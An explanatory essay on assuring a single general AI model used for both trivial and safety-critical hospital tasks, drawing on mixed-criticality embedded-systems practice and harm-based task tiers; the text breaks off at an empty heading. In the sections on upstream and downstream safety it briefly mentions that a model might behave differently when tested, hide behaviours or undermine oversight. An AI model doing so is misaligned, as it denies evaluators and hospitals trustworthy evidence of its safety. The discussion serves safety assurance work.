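# Using One General AI Model for Both Trivial and Safety-Critical Tasks

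## Why one model for every task is an assurance problem

A general model, also called a foundation model, is a large AI model that a company trains for many uses rather than one product. The same model can answer a visitor's question about lunch and check whether a prescribed dose is too high. An organisation that uses it for both must ask whether the safety-critical use can meet a high standard if the harmless uses beside it do not. Safety engineers know this question from ordinary computers.

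Take an invented hospital. It pays for access to one general model over the internet and uses it for three tasks:

- **Task A, canteen and room-booking chat.** Staff and visitors ask what is for lunch and reserve meeting rooms.
- **Task B, discharge letters.** The model drafts the letter that goes to a patient's family doctor, working from the hospital record. A hospital doctor reads the draft and signs it.
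- **Task C, dose checks.** The model reads each new prescription together with the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, and warns the ward pharmacist if the dose looks wrong.

A mistake in the canteen chat leaves somebody without a meeting room. A discharge letter that omits a change of blood thinner can mislead the family doctor for weeks, and a dose check that misses a tenfold morphine overdose can kill a patient within hours.

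Criticality is how bad the consequences are if a task goes wrong, comes late or does not happen at all. *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2022), a review of research on computers that run both critical and trivial software, instead defines it as the level of assurance against failure that a component needs, and notes that standards and papers disagree about the meaning. For the hospital, it is safer to start from the harm, because a missed overdose is just as deadly if nobody has decided how much assurance the dose check needs.

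Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety-critical system is usually defined as one whose failure could cost lives or seriously damage property or the environment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply that definition to the most capable general models and conclude that they meet it in some deployment contexts. So the same hospital model is safety-critical when used at the pharmacist's desk but not when used in the canteen.

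A tier is a group of tasks of similar criticality that receive the same safeguards and the same standard of evidence. Someone at the hospital assigns each task to a tier based on the task's criticality and has to defend that decision. The idea that evidence should grow with the stakes is old. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) says that engineers expect a more detailed argument the more critical, novel and uncertain a system is.

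Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, grades uses of generative AI similarly. Making pictures to replace stock photos needs little oversight and no formal process. Summarising the results of medical investigations, which is close to what the discharge letters do, requires the user to foresee likely failures, take steps to prevent or catch them, and monitor the results. The effort can resemble building a custom software system more than using a vendor's program. Direct control of treatment ranks higher still, and Alexander thinks it should take a long time to get there. The hospital's dose check falls between the last two, because a pharmacist stands between the model and the patient. This protection depends on how closely the pharmacist still reads the prescriptions that the model doesn't flag.

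The evidence has to come from both the provider, which makes the model, and the deployer, here the hospital, which puts it to a particular use. Other firms often sit between them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a chain in which one company creates a general model, and that company or others then modify the model, add safety components and build several different systems on it. As a result, the hospital knows its wards and patients but can see very little of how the model was made. The provider, which knows how it trained the model, has probably never heard of the hospital's pharmacy.

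### One set of weights, three prompts

A general model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that the provider adjusts during training and then leaves fixed until it releases a new version. For each request, the hospital's software sends the model a prompt, which is all the text the model receives, including the hospital's standing instructions, any attached documents and the question. The model computes its answer from the prompt and the weights.

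The hospital's engineers wrote three sets of instructions for the same model, so the canteen chat and the dose check differ mainly in their prompts. The provider runs the model on computers that handle requests from many customers at once, so a prescription from the ward may wait in the same queue as questions about the canteen menu and another customer's homework.

### The rule for shared systems

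A fault in a trivial part of a shared system can bring down a critical one, so safety engineers hold every part to the highest standard that any part needs, unless someone shows that the parts are separate. Burns and Davis write that without protection against such faults, engineers would have to build all components to the strictest standard present, at a potentially massive increase in cost. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronics industry association, likewise says that if a team combines software of different quality and takes no further measures, the whole deserves no more trust than its worst element.

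A team is exempt from the rule if it has evidence of freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one element cannot spread to another and cause it to break a safety requirement. In cars and aircraft, this evidence usually rests on partitions, which are enforced boundaries that limit the memory, time and devices a program can use. Designers do not always build such boundaries. *Jiao* (2026), a paper on robot software, describes conventional robots in which motor control, perception and the user interface all run in shared memory, which makes safety certification harder. The hospital's arrangement is similar.

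Single requests to a general model are largely separate from one another. Each starts from the same fixed weights, and a question about soup in the canteen chat does not change those weights or overwrite the dose check's memory. This is a reason to think the problem may be tractable. But the rule still applies, because whoever claims separation must prove it, and the tasks share more than memory. If the provider retrains the model to make it more pleasant in conversation, the weights that check doses change as well. If lunchtime chat overloads the serving computers, a warning can arrive after the nurse has given the drug. There is also no obvious place to draw a boundary inside the model, since the same weights produce both the chat's answers and the dose warnings.

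If the hospital cannot show separation, it has two ways to go on using the model for everything, and both are unattractive.

The hospital can assure all chat with the model to the same standard as its medical uses. Carmakers do something similar, which ZVEI calls "Maximum ASIL" design after the automotive grades of safety integrity: the team develops all the software in a control unit to the highest grade that any function in it requires. Nobody has to design partitions, the software needs no running time for safeguards between parts, and the unimportant functions improve too. ZVEI regards the approach as typical where a large share of the software is safety-related, but warns that it works badly with "black-box" software from third parties, because the buyer often does not know how the supplier developed it and cannot influence the process. The approach therefore suits the hospital poorly,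 since only part of its use of the model is safety-related and a closed model from an outside provider is a black box.

The difficulty of assuring a general-purpose model goes deeper than cost. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls full verification of such models technically remote, and adds that for many open-ended tasks it is hard even to specify what the model should do. Medical-grade assurance demands less than full verification, but it still needs a stated requirement to test against. A hospital can write such requirements for a dose check, but it is much less clear what would count as a correct reply to a visitor who asks where to take an elderly mother for lunch. Even if a hospital managed to assure the model for every task, errors could remain, because development to the highest grade does not make software free of errors, as ZVEI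 says of cars. Nothing in a single-model design stops such an error from spreading.

The alternative is to assure medical uses in the same way as chat. The hospital tries the model for a few weeks, the staff like it, and complaints reveal the remaining faults. This is sensible for the canteen, because people notice a wrong menu at once and it does little harm. A missed overdose produces no complaint at the time, because the pharmacist sees no warning, just as when the dose is right. Alexander cautions that a use that seemed to work in a prototype may prove unviable for reasons of reliability, safety or security.

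Few hospitals would deliberately choose to use one model for every task, but it is easy to drift into doing so. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), in prevailing practice a single model is expected to serve many roles across diverse contexts. In many safety-critical robots, by contrast, a high-performance controller can act only while a separate monitor certifies that the robot remains in conditions where safety can be enforced, so capability and assurance come from different components. The hospital has bought a capable model but does not yet have anything that provides the assurance.

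### Upstream and downstream safety

Whether recent work on AI safety provides that assurance depends on the distinction between upstream and downstream safety, set out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* by McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) of the University of York. Upstream safety concerns the model regardless of its use, including whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon or behaves differently when tested. Downstream safety concerns one use in its setting, such as this dose check, on these wards, with this pharmacist. Conventional safety engineering is downstream work because it treats safety as a property that depends on context.

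Habli and colleagues give an example of downstream work. They examined a model that had learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They began with the clinical hazard of sudden dose changes, which can send blood pressure dangerously up or down or disturb the heart's rhythm. They counted a change as sudden if consecutive doses differed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. They found such changes in 3% of cases under the clinicians' decisions and in 35% under the model's recommendations. They then gave the model the relative change in dose as an extra input, and added a term to its training objective that penalised changes in proportion to how far they exceeded 0.75. After retraining, the model recommended sudden changes in 8% of the same patient cases.

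That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and resembling clinicians does not necessarily help patients. The example is good assurance because a reviewer can trace each step from the danger at the bedside to a term in the training mathematics. The hospital cannot use the same method with its general model. It can rewrite the prompt, and perhaps train an adapted copy if the provider allows it, but the provider controls the original training, which was not designed with dose checks in mind.

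Some evidence does come from the provider's side of the chain, but most of it doesn't address the specific task for which the model will be used. When the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, they looked at biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and how well the safeguards held. These are sensible things to test, but a hospital pharmacist can learn almost nothing from them about how reliably the model answers questions about morphine.

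The thresholds are also far above the scale of harm that matters on a hospital ward. Feakins and colleagues discuss an influential proposal for arguing that advanced models are safe, which defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a known hazard, such as a badly specified goal, should count only once it reaches that scale. Under this definition, a provider could soundly argue that its model will cause no catastrophe even if a fault in it killed one patient a month in every hospital using it.

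Testing the dose check thoroughly would tell the hospital a lot, and for a narrow task with clear right answers it might be the most useful evidence available, but there are two limits to relying on this downstream work alone. First, a model might hide behaviours during testing or undermine oversight. Habli and colleagues argue that developers should establish with high confidence that a model does neither, whatever its eventual use, and a hospital can't establish this itself. Second, safety engineers treat a good test record as only one part of the case for safety. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the hospital made none of the corresponding decisions about its model. In a companion paper, *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) observe that the way developers build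 general-purpose systems can be too complex for established, context-specific methods of assurance.

The York researchers combine upstream and downstream safety. McDermid and colleagues describe upstream safety as contributing to downstream safety while also mattering in its own right. Habli and colleagues propose that each system have its own safety argument, which can draw on a shared argument about the general model. The hospital would then need three arguments of very different lengths, all relying on one from the provider.

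This seems right but incomplete. The hospital must also support a claim that connects the three arguments, that nothing about the canteen chat can spoil the dose check. The provider cannot make that claim because it does not know that the hospital uses the model for both. An argument about the dose check will also leave the claim out unless its writer counts the canteen as part of the setting.

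## How embedded systems let critical and trivial software share a computer

Like the hospital, makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices have to support the claim that a trivial program cannot disrupt a critical one on the same computer. They use embedded systems, which are computers built into a machine to do a fixed job, such as controlling the brakes. Putting several functions on one computer saves money, space, weight and power. According to Burns and Davis, this is why most complex embedded systems in cars and aircraft are becoming mixed-criticality systems, in which tasks of different criticality share hardware or software.

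*A Survey of Mixed-Criticality Systems Implementation Techniques* (Muttillo, Pomante and Valente, 2016) describes a small drone in which one chip handles flight control, video processing and debug lights. If the flight controller misses a deadline, the drone crash-lands. Video processing also has deadlines, but the drone can fly safely without it, and the debug lights matter little. Flight control runs without an operating system on its own processors, in a programmable part of the chip. Video object tracking runs under Linux on two ordinary processor cores.

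### Integrity levels

An integrity level is a grade that determines how rigorously a team must develop and test a piece of software. *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?* (Esper, Nelissen and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers assign it. The engineers list the system's functions and ask what would happen if each ran wrongly, late or not at all. They rate the consequences, check whether anything else in the system would prevent or soften them, and then assign the level. Each industry has its own scale.

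| Standard | Field | Levels, strictest first | What the level depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | A to E | Worst effect of a failure, from loss of the aircraft to no effect on safety |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | D to A, then ordinary quality management | Severity of harm, likelihood of the dangerous situation, and the driver's ability to control it |
| IEC 61508 | Industry in general | 4 to 1 | How reliably the safety function has to work |
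| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | C to A | Worst injury to which the software could contribute |

All four standards apply the highest level present to everything on a shared system unless the parts are separate, but each sets its own terms for the exemption. IEC 61508 requires the team to show that the functions are independent in both memory and time, or that it controls any breach of that independence, and to document the justification. Under DO-178C, components that engineers cannot show to be sufficiently independent count as one component, whose level depends on the worst failure to which any part could contribute. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to cars, requires freedom from interference for levels to be mixed. Under IEC 62304, each part of a medical program inherits the class of the whole unless the manufacturer explains in writing how it has segregated that part.

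A fault can have severe consequences even when its level is low. Esper and colleagues show that when two faults in a car are equally deadly and equally hard for the driver to control, one may get the lowest ISO 26262 level and the other the highest, because the first is much less likely to cause harm on the road. A driver's ability to react can also lower the level by two steps. The levels therefore indicate how much care to take in development, not which functions the car could best do without.

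### Separating memory, time and devices

A team can avoid raising every function to the highest safety level by giving each one separate hardware or putting them in partitions on shared hardware.

Memory protection stops one program from changing another's data. The processor checks each memory access and blocks any outside the addresses the running program may use. Esper and colleagues consider this especially important because the most severe software failures typically involve corrupted data. When a critical program has to exchange information with a less critical one, it must be able to check what it receives, and a one-way message is safer than memory that both can write to.

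A program can also do damage without touching another program's memory, by holding the processor or some other resource that a critical program is waiting for. ARINC 653, a specification for aircraft operating systems, uses fixed time slots to prevent programs from holding the processor. The operating system gives each partition the processor in a repeating cycle and takes it away at the end of the slot, whether or not the program has finished. Within its slot, a partition can run its tasks in order of priority. Fixed slots leave the processor idle some of the time, because each slot has to be long enough for the worst case and most runs finish well before that.

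Guaranteeing tasks their processor time has proved harder than protecting their memory. A kernel is the core part of an operating system, which controls access to the hardware. Heiser (2026) reports in *MCS safety* that one kernel, seL4, has had mathematically proved memory isolation for about 15 years. Its developers later added some time isolation and are still working to prove that critical tasks will always meet their deadlines.

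Devices also need boundaries. A network card or camera can interrupt the processor at any moment, and if it serves a trivial program, the interruption takes time from whatever critical program is running. Burns and Davis agree with researchers who say that people often overlook this. For actuators, the robot design in *Jiao* gives a small safety partition direct control of the circuits that enable the motors, apply the brakes and trigger an emergency stop, so the partition can halt the arm whatever command the main controller sends.

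The operating system that enforces the partitions must meet the highest level required of any program it separates, because a fault there could remove all the boundaries at once. That would be a common-cause failure, in which parts meant to be independent fail together for the same reason. Partitioning therefore concentrates the need for high-grade software in the critical program and in the comparatively small piece of software that enforces the boundaries.

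### Shared caches and buses on multicore chips

A core is the part of a chip that executes a program. On a chip with one core, a program has the whole machine to itself during its time slot. A multicore chip runs several programs at the same time. Its cores usually share the bus to main memory and a cache, which is a small, fast memory for recently used data. A video program on one core can push the brake program's data out of the cache or fill the bus with traffic. The brake program can then compute the right answer too late, even though every program has used only the memory it was allowed to use. A shared resource through which one task can change another's result or timing is called an interference channel.

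*Jiao* measures the effect on an industrial robot arm whose controller runs in one-millisecond cycles. In a ten-minute run alongside ordinary perception software, 2.04% of cycles strayed more than 50 microseconds from their usual length, and the worst strayed by 321.5 microseconds. When the researchers replayed the same workload with partitions in place, the worst deviation fell to 32.8 microseconds. The controller didn't skip a cycle in either run, so the experiment shows that partitions made the timing steadier, not that they prevented an accident. It also covers only one kind of workload.

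Programs with separate cores and memory regions can still interfere with each other, because their data travels over shared wiring. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (Benz, 2026) covers chips in which specialised accelerators move large amounts of data over the same connections as time-critical programs. In a chip designed for cars, extra hardware on those connections restored the performance of the critical programs.

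Aviation authorities responded with guidance specific to multicore chips. An international group of certification officials published a position paper in 2014 and revised it in 2016 as CAST-32A. CAST-32A set ten objectives for software at levels A and B and six for level C, and it did not apply to levels D and E. An applicant has to identify the chip's interference channels, mitigate them and verify the mitigation. The applicant can test this by running programs on the other cores that load a shared resource as heavily as possible, then measuring how much the critical program slows down. The European regulator replaced CAST-32A with its own guidance, AMC 20-193, in January 2022, and the American regulator followed in January 2024 with an almost identical document, AC 20-193.

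The first certification of a mixed-criticality multicore system for aircraft came in 2021, seven years after the original paper. That is slow, given that engineers already know what kinds of resources a chip's cores share. Someone looking for shared resources inside a general model starts out knowing much less.

### Vestal's two estimates

Partitions with fixed slots are safe but wasteful, because a critical task's slot must cover its worst-case execution time, the longest the task could take. Nobody knows this number with certainty, so engineers either estimate it from the longest run they saw in testing or analyse the code under pessimistic assumptions, which gives a much larger figure.

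In 2007 Steve Vestal of Honeywell Aerospace turned this uncertainty into a scheduling method. As Burns and Davis explain, the method was based on the observation that the worst-case time estimate for a piece of code depends on how much confidence its criticality demands. The code has only one true worst case, but engineers need to be surer that they have not underestimated it when the code is more critical. Burns and Davis give the example of a task for which a budget of 55 time units has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being too short on any run. Cutting that chance to 1 in a billion requires a budget of 70.

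In the common two-level version of Vestal's model, each task has a period *T* (the shortest time between its starts), a deadline *D*, a criticality level *L*, and two estimates of its running time. *C*(LO) is the ordinary estimate and *C*(HI) the cautious one, with *C*(LO) ≤ *C*(HI) for critical tasks. The system begins in a normal mode and runs every task. If a critical task runs longer than its *C*(LO), the system switches to a high-criticality mode, where it guarantees deadlines only for critical tasks and can drop the rest.

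Suppose a critical task and a minor task share one processor. Both start every 10 milliseconds and must finish before their next start. The critical task should take 3 ms but could take up to 6, and the minor task takes 5. If the engineers reserve time for the worst case, they need 6 + 5 = 11 ms in every 10. They must then buy a faster processor or remove the minor task.

Vestal's approach makes both tasks fit. The processor runs the critical task first. Normally that task ends at 3 ms and the minor one runs from 3 to 8 ms, which leaves 2 ms to spare. If the critical task is still running at 3 ms, the system drops the minor task for that cycle, and the critical task finishes by 6 ms at the latest. The engineers have to check that 3 + 5 ≤ 10 in normal mode and 6 ≤ 10 in high-criticality mode. They don't have to fit 6 + 5 ms into the cycle, because they don't guarantee the minor task when the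 critical one overruns.

The order of the tasks matters. If the minor task ran first, it would finish at 5 ms. The critical task would then exceed its normal allowance at 8 ms and might not finish until 11 ms. Dropping the minor task at 8 ms wouldn't help, because it would already have used its time.

With these numbers, priority alone would protect the critical task, and the minor task would merely finish late if it weren't dropped. Dropping becomes essential when the minor task is also the more urgent one, a case that Heiser singles out because such work must be allowed to interrupt the critical task. If the minor task instead needs 2 ms every 4 ms, the average load is the same, but the critical task can no longer go first because the minor task would miss its first deadline at 4 ms. So the minor task runs from 0 to 2 ms and from 4 to 6 ms, and the critical task runs in the gaps and normally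 finishes at 7 ms. If it hasn't finished by then, the system drops the minor task, and the critical task runs alone from 7 to 10 ms, completing its 6 ms of work exactly at the deadline. If the system noticed the overrun only at 9 ms, the minor task would already have run for another millisecond and the critical task would finish late. Engineers must therefore analyse the switch between modes as well as the modes themselves, because, as Burns and Davis note, a system can meet all its deadlines in each mode and still miss one during the change.

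### Criticality as a scheduling priority

Vestal's paper started a large field of research, and Burns and Davis published the fourteenth and final edition of their review of the field in February 2026. Some of the sharpest criticism came from engineers who compared the model with the safety standards. Rolf Ernst and Marco Di Natale argued in 2016 that researchers had given "criticality" a meaning it does not have in the standards. There, an integrity level sets how rigorously software must be developed, whereas the scheduling papers use it to decide which task the system sacrifices.

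Burns and Davis repeat two of the critics' examples, both from ISO 26262. In the first, a function has a low grade only because it is unlikely to fail, but its failure would have more serious consequences than that of a higher-grade function. Dropping the first function to save the second makes matters worse. In the second example, the standard allows engineers to build a high-grade function from several lower-grade components that work in different ways, so that another can take over if one fails. A scheduler that drops one of these components because of its low grade removes the backup that the safety argument relies on.

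Esper and colleagues also object that Vestal's model does not separate critical tasks from minor ones in time, because a critical task's response time depends on how the scheduler handles the minor ones. They expect that a developer would find it very difficult to convince a certification authority otherwise. IEC 61508 does recognise dropping less important functions, which it calls graceful degradation, but its example is a system that stops logging errors to keep control functions running after a hardware failure. Esper and colleagues recommend that designers suspend only tasks with no safety role. By that test, the hospital could suspend the canteen chat, but not the discharge letters, to protect the dose check.

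Defenders of the model reply that critics confuse its two purposes, verification and survivability. For verification, engineers need to prove only that the critical tasks will meet their deadlines whatever happens. Survivability concerns how much of the remaining work a system can keep going after something has gone wrong. On this view, Burns and Davis say, the model requires a limit on how much the minor tasks can delay the critical ones, but it doesn't require a designer to drop everything after a tiny overrun. Within that limit, the designer may let minor jobs finish, run them less often, shorten them or move them to another processor. A well-built high-integrity system should always run in the normal mode anyway, and the switch out of it exists only as a possibility that the proof can use.

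Some researchers have also accepted the complaint about the word "criticality". They use it only for verification and give each application a separate importance rank, which determines what the system drops first. Burns has suggested that "multi-model systems" would be a better name for the field, because its essential feature is that the same task has more than one set of assumed parameters.

Gu, Easwaran and colleagues (2020), in *Resource Efficient Isolation Mechanisms in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, address a different weakness. Many schedulers drop every minor task in the system when one critical task overruns, on the assumption that all the other critical tasks will overrun too. This is implausible in a car, where cruise control needs extra time when its cameras and laser sensors deliver dense data, while the load on anti-lock braking depends mainly on speed and tyre friction. Gu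 and colleagues set a limit for each component on how many of its critical tasks may overrun together before the rest of the system has to react. Up to that limit, the component drops only its own minor tasks. Their method did better than earlier ones in simulations, but its benefit in a real car depends on designers correctly judging which overruns are independent.

The replies largely answer the objection to the word, but the isolation problem remains. Burns and Davis themselves wrote in 2022 that flexible scheduling needs partitions that can change while the system runs, whereas certified systems need complete separation or at least fixed partitions. They added that the two bodies of research are not easily combined. Partitioning is therefore a sounder idea to borrow from embedded systems than Vestal's scheduling.

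### Conditions for safe sharing

With any technique, something other than the trivial program has to enforce the boundary, and the boundary must hold when the system is changed after delivery. Carmakers usually fix a control unit's configuration at the factory, but *Jiao* describes industrial robots whose users keep adjusting force limits and motor settings, often without knowing how the shared computer works. Each adjustment can invalidate the assumptions behind the original safety analysis.

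The team also needs a complete list of shared resources, because partitioning protects only the resources its designers thought to divide. Such a list is hard to complete even in this mature field. Burns and Davis's first open problem is to analyze buses, networks and memory access together with the processor, since much of the theory had covered only the processor.

The system must detect an overrun while there is still time to act. This is easy for running time, because a hardware timer can measure 3 ms regardless of what the task is computing. But the monitor must not depend on the task it monitors. If another program blocks a resource that the task and its monitor both need, both stall, so Esper and colleagues suggest putting them in different partitions.

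Finally, the system needs a safe way to suspend or drop minor work. Santy, Nelissen and Goossens (2013), in *Improving Mixed-Criticality System Consistency and Behavior on Multiprocessor Platforms*, warn that killing a task halfway through may leave shared data inconsistent, which can bring the system down. They prefer to let a minor job finish late if the critical tasks still meet their deadlines, and they also work out when the system can safely resume suspended tasks. The hospital would face similar questions if it suspended the canteen chat during an outage.

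Shedding is harder on the accelerator chips that run neural networks, because many of them cannot stop a job once it has begun. Sprave, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Mixed-Criticality Applications for the Versal AI-Engines*, built a two-mode scheduler for one such chip. They calculate the latest safe moment to switch modes as the critical task's deadline minus its worst-case running time and the delay of the switch, which includes the longest time a minor job might still need. In the first example above, with a single accelerator that cannot interrupt its work, the critical task has to start by 4 ms, but a minor job that has just begun will occupy the accelerator for 5 ms, so any decision made after the critical task arrives is too late. Sprave and colleagues avoid this problem by always keeping one of the chip's computing units free of minor work. With a driving workload, their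 scheduler cut idle time by 65.5% and doubled the minor work done, compared with a design that dedicates hardware to each criticality level.

Engineers can instead change the chip. Guan, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *MESC* that an urgent job on a conventional accelerator might wait up to several hundred million clock cycles for a less important one to finish. They redesigned an open-source accelerator so that it can pause between individual instructions, which cut the delays at least 250-fold and added less than 5% overhead. They also keep the less important tasks running whenever no critical task needs the processor, because they believe practical systems cannot tolerate losing that work altogether.

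This scheduling theory can ensure that the dose check answers before the nurse gives the drug, but not that the answer is right. Memory partitions prevent other programs from corrupting the data the check relies on, but they do not detect mistakes in the check's own reasoning. *Jiao* adds checks on messages that cross between partitions, using a checksum to detect damage, a sequence number to detect repeats and a timestamp to detect delay. If a general model misjudged a tenfold morphine overdose as safe, its reply would pass all three.

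## Sorting tasks by the harm a wrong answer can do

A hospital has to decide which tasks are critical before it can protect them from the trivial ones. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair later. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its systems failed to meet their safety requirements. The failures began earlier, when engineers missed a hazard or wrote the wrong requirement. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

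### Five questions about each task

The hospital can sort its tasks by asking the same five questions about each one.

1. What decision does the output feed? A dose warning feeds the pharmacist's decision to release a drug. If nobody can say what decision an output feeds, the hospital has not yet defined the task.
2. What is the worst credible harm if the output is wrong, late or missing? "Credible" rules out freak chains of events. Nuclear engineers make a similar judgement when they choose the largest credible tsunami that a plant must withstand.
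3. Who would catch an error, and how soon? The answer has to be a person or device other than the model, and the catch has to come before the harm.
4. Can anyone undo the harm?
5. How many people does the same error reach?

It also needs a rule that turns the answers into a tier. In a simple three-tier rule, the worst credible harm sets the starting tier: tier 1 for inconvenience, tier 2 for harm that people recover from, and tier 3 for death or permanent injury. A task moves down one tier if the hospital has evidence that somebody reliably catches errors in time to prevent or undo the harm. It moves up one if an error reaches so many people that small harms add up to something the hospital would not accept. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the hospital assumes the worst case.

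| | A: canteen chat | B: discharge letter, doctor reads it | B: discharge letter, nobody reads it | C: dose check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision it feeds | Where to eat or meet | What the family doctor prescribes | What the family doctor prescribes | Whether the pharmacist releases the drug |
| Worst credible harm | A missed lunch or meeting | A stroke or fatal bleed after the letter omits a change of blood thinner | The same | Death from an overdose |
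| Who catches an error, and when | The user, within minutes | The hospital doctor, before the letter leaves | The family doctor or the patient, perhaps weeks later | Possibly the pharmacist or a nurse, within hours |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes | Yes, until the letter leaves | Often not | Only if somebody notices quickly |
| People it reaches | Staff and visitors | Every patient who goes home | Every patient who goes home | Every patient with a prescription |
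| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The discharge letter starts in tier 3 because a wrong one can kill, and drops to tier 2 only because a doctor reads it. If the hospital sends 80 patients home a day and one draft in 200 omits a change of medicine, there will be 146 bad drafts a year. If the doctors catch nine in ten, about 15 will reach a family doctor. If the doctors stop reading the drafts, all 146 will, even with the same model and prompt.

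A doctor with 40 drafted letters to sign at the end of a shift may sign them without reading them, even if she never decided to stop checking. The hospital should keep counting how often doctors correct the drafts. If corrections fall to zero, either the model has stopped making mistakes or the doctors have stopped reading. Until it has checked, the hospital should assume the doctors have stopped reading.

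A pharmacist's review does not justify a lower tier for the dose check in the way that a doctor's review does for letters. The doctor who signs a letter sees the whole draft, including any errors, but the pharmacist gets no sign that anything is wrong when the model misses an overdose. The hospital could move the dose check to a lower tier if it showed that pharmacists still catch the overdoses the model misses. It would have to measure this rather than assume it, since everyone involved would like it to be true.

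Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical systems need different methods of development and justification, not just more effort with everyday methods. The confidence that evaluators need can differ by orders of magnitude between a home fridge and a system that can kill. On this view, the boundary below tier 3 matters most, even if a three-tier scale looks crude. If the hospital mistakenly puts a tier 3 task in tier 2, a few more weeks of the same testing won't give evaluators the confidence they need.

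### Rating the decision to deploy

Bloomfield and Rushby also advise evaluators to rate the criticality of their decision as well as that of the system. The decision is usually whether to let a system into use. Rating it means asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone detected it, and whether the organisation could recover.

Suppose the hospital's managers want to try the dose check on one ward for two weeks, while pharmacists go on checking every prescription by hand. A faulty model would do little harm in that time, and the managers could switch it off the day they found the fault. Now suppose they want to use it on every ward and leave half the pharmacy posts unfilled. The model, the task and the tier are the same, but a fault could now go unnoticed for months, and switching the model off would not fill the empty posts. The managers need much stronger evidence for the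 second decision than for the first.

One risk is that a hospital can reach the second arrangement through a series of small steps, each easy to reverse and lightly examined. It helps to identify in advance the step after which going back becomes hard, and to require the full evidence before taking it.

The question about numbers comes from a warning in the same paper that minor risks may become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. A tired doctor's confusing sentence confuses one reader, but a general model that tends to write that sentence can put it in every letter from every hospital that uses the model. A provider may therefore have to put a task in a higher tier than any single hospital would.

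No formula determines how many small harms equal one large one. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how to compare distress among a chatbot's many users with the risk that an AI-controlled chemical plant injures people nearby, and they treat the answer as a value judgement. That judgement depends partly on who bears the risk and who benefits. The hospital's managers can at least write down the number at which they would move a task to a higher harm category, before they have a reason to want a particular answer.

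### Grading AI by its influence on a safety function

The tiers above grade harm. The law has its own risk classes, and engineers who build AI into machinery use a narrower scale, which grades how much influence the AI has over a safety function (one that exists to prevent harm, such as an emergency stop). The scale is in ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to develop safety functions.

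TR 5469 defines six usage levels for electrical and electronic systems, so the hospital examples below go slightly beyond its intended scope.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Nearest example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, which can act automatically on the AI's output | A dose check that blocks prescriptions by itself |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but with no automatic decisions | A dose check that only warns the pharmacist |
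| B1 | A tool for developing a function that can decide automatically | The model writes code for a drug pump's automatic cut-off |
| B2 | A tool for developing a function that cannot decide automatically | The model writes code for the pump's information screen |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Discharge letters whose errors lead to more wrong prescriptions for others to catch |
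| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, thanks to sufficient separation and control | The canteen chat, if the hospital can prove the separation |

Level D is the useful one for a hospital with a single model. A task does not qualify for level D just because it is trivial, so the canteen chat belongs in level C until the hospital shows that the chat cannot affect the dose check.

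A task with only indirect influence on safety functions can still do serious harm. A discharge letter that nobody reads stays in level C because its influence is indirect, but it can kill, so it belongs in tier 3. The hospital needs both the usage level, to identify where a fault could spread, and the tier, to rate how much harm it could do there.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. They need additional methods for class II, and nobody can yet name a sufficient set of methods for class III. A large general model probably falls into class III for most critical uses. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar view. They argue that because nobody understands in detail how such models work, evaluators have to fall back on random testing and simulated attacks, which give very low confidence.

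A technical report informs engineers but does not bind them. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies that produced it, are working on a successor series, TS 22440. Its first part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, is to contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope has not changed. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which gives worked examples, ended on April 11, 2026.

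### When nobody knows the task in advance

This sorting assumes that the hospital knows what each task is. The canteen chat is in tier 1 because people are supposed to ask it about lunch and meeting rooms. But a visitor may ask whether the soup contains peanuts, and a wrong answer could kill someone with an allergy. A nurse with the chat open may ask it how much paracetamol to give a 20-kilogram child. The general model behind the chat will answer unless the hospital prevents it.

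In an open chat, the user sets the task one message at a time, so the procedure fails at its first question because nobody knows which decision the next answer will inform. Bloomfield and Rushby leave the hazard analysis of general models to application developers, who know how the model will be used, but the developer of an open chat knows little more about this than the provider does. The users are also members of the public, whereas trained operators run many of the critical systems from which engineers learned their methods.

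OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million users ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), which carries a Reuters story. The figure is the company's own and almost a year old. Even very rare failures matter at that volume. If one in a million of those users put off urgent care because of an answer, that would be 40 people a day.

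OpenAI has also developed a separate product, ChatGPT Health, where users can upload their medical records. In July 2026 people could join a waiting list for it. A separate product gives the provider a defined task to assess, but users can still ask about chest pain in the ordinary chat.

### The Wan and Winters lawsuits

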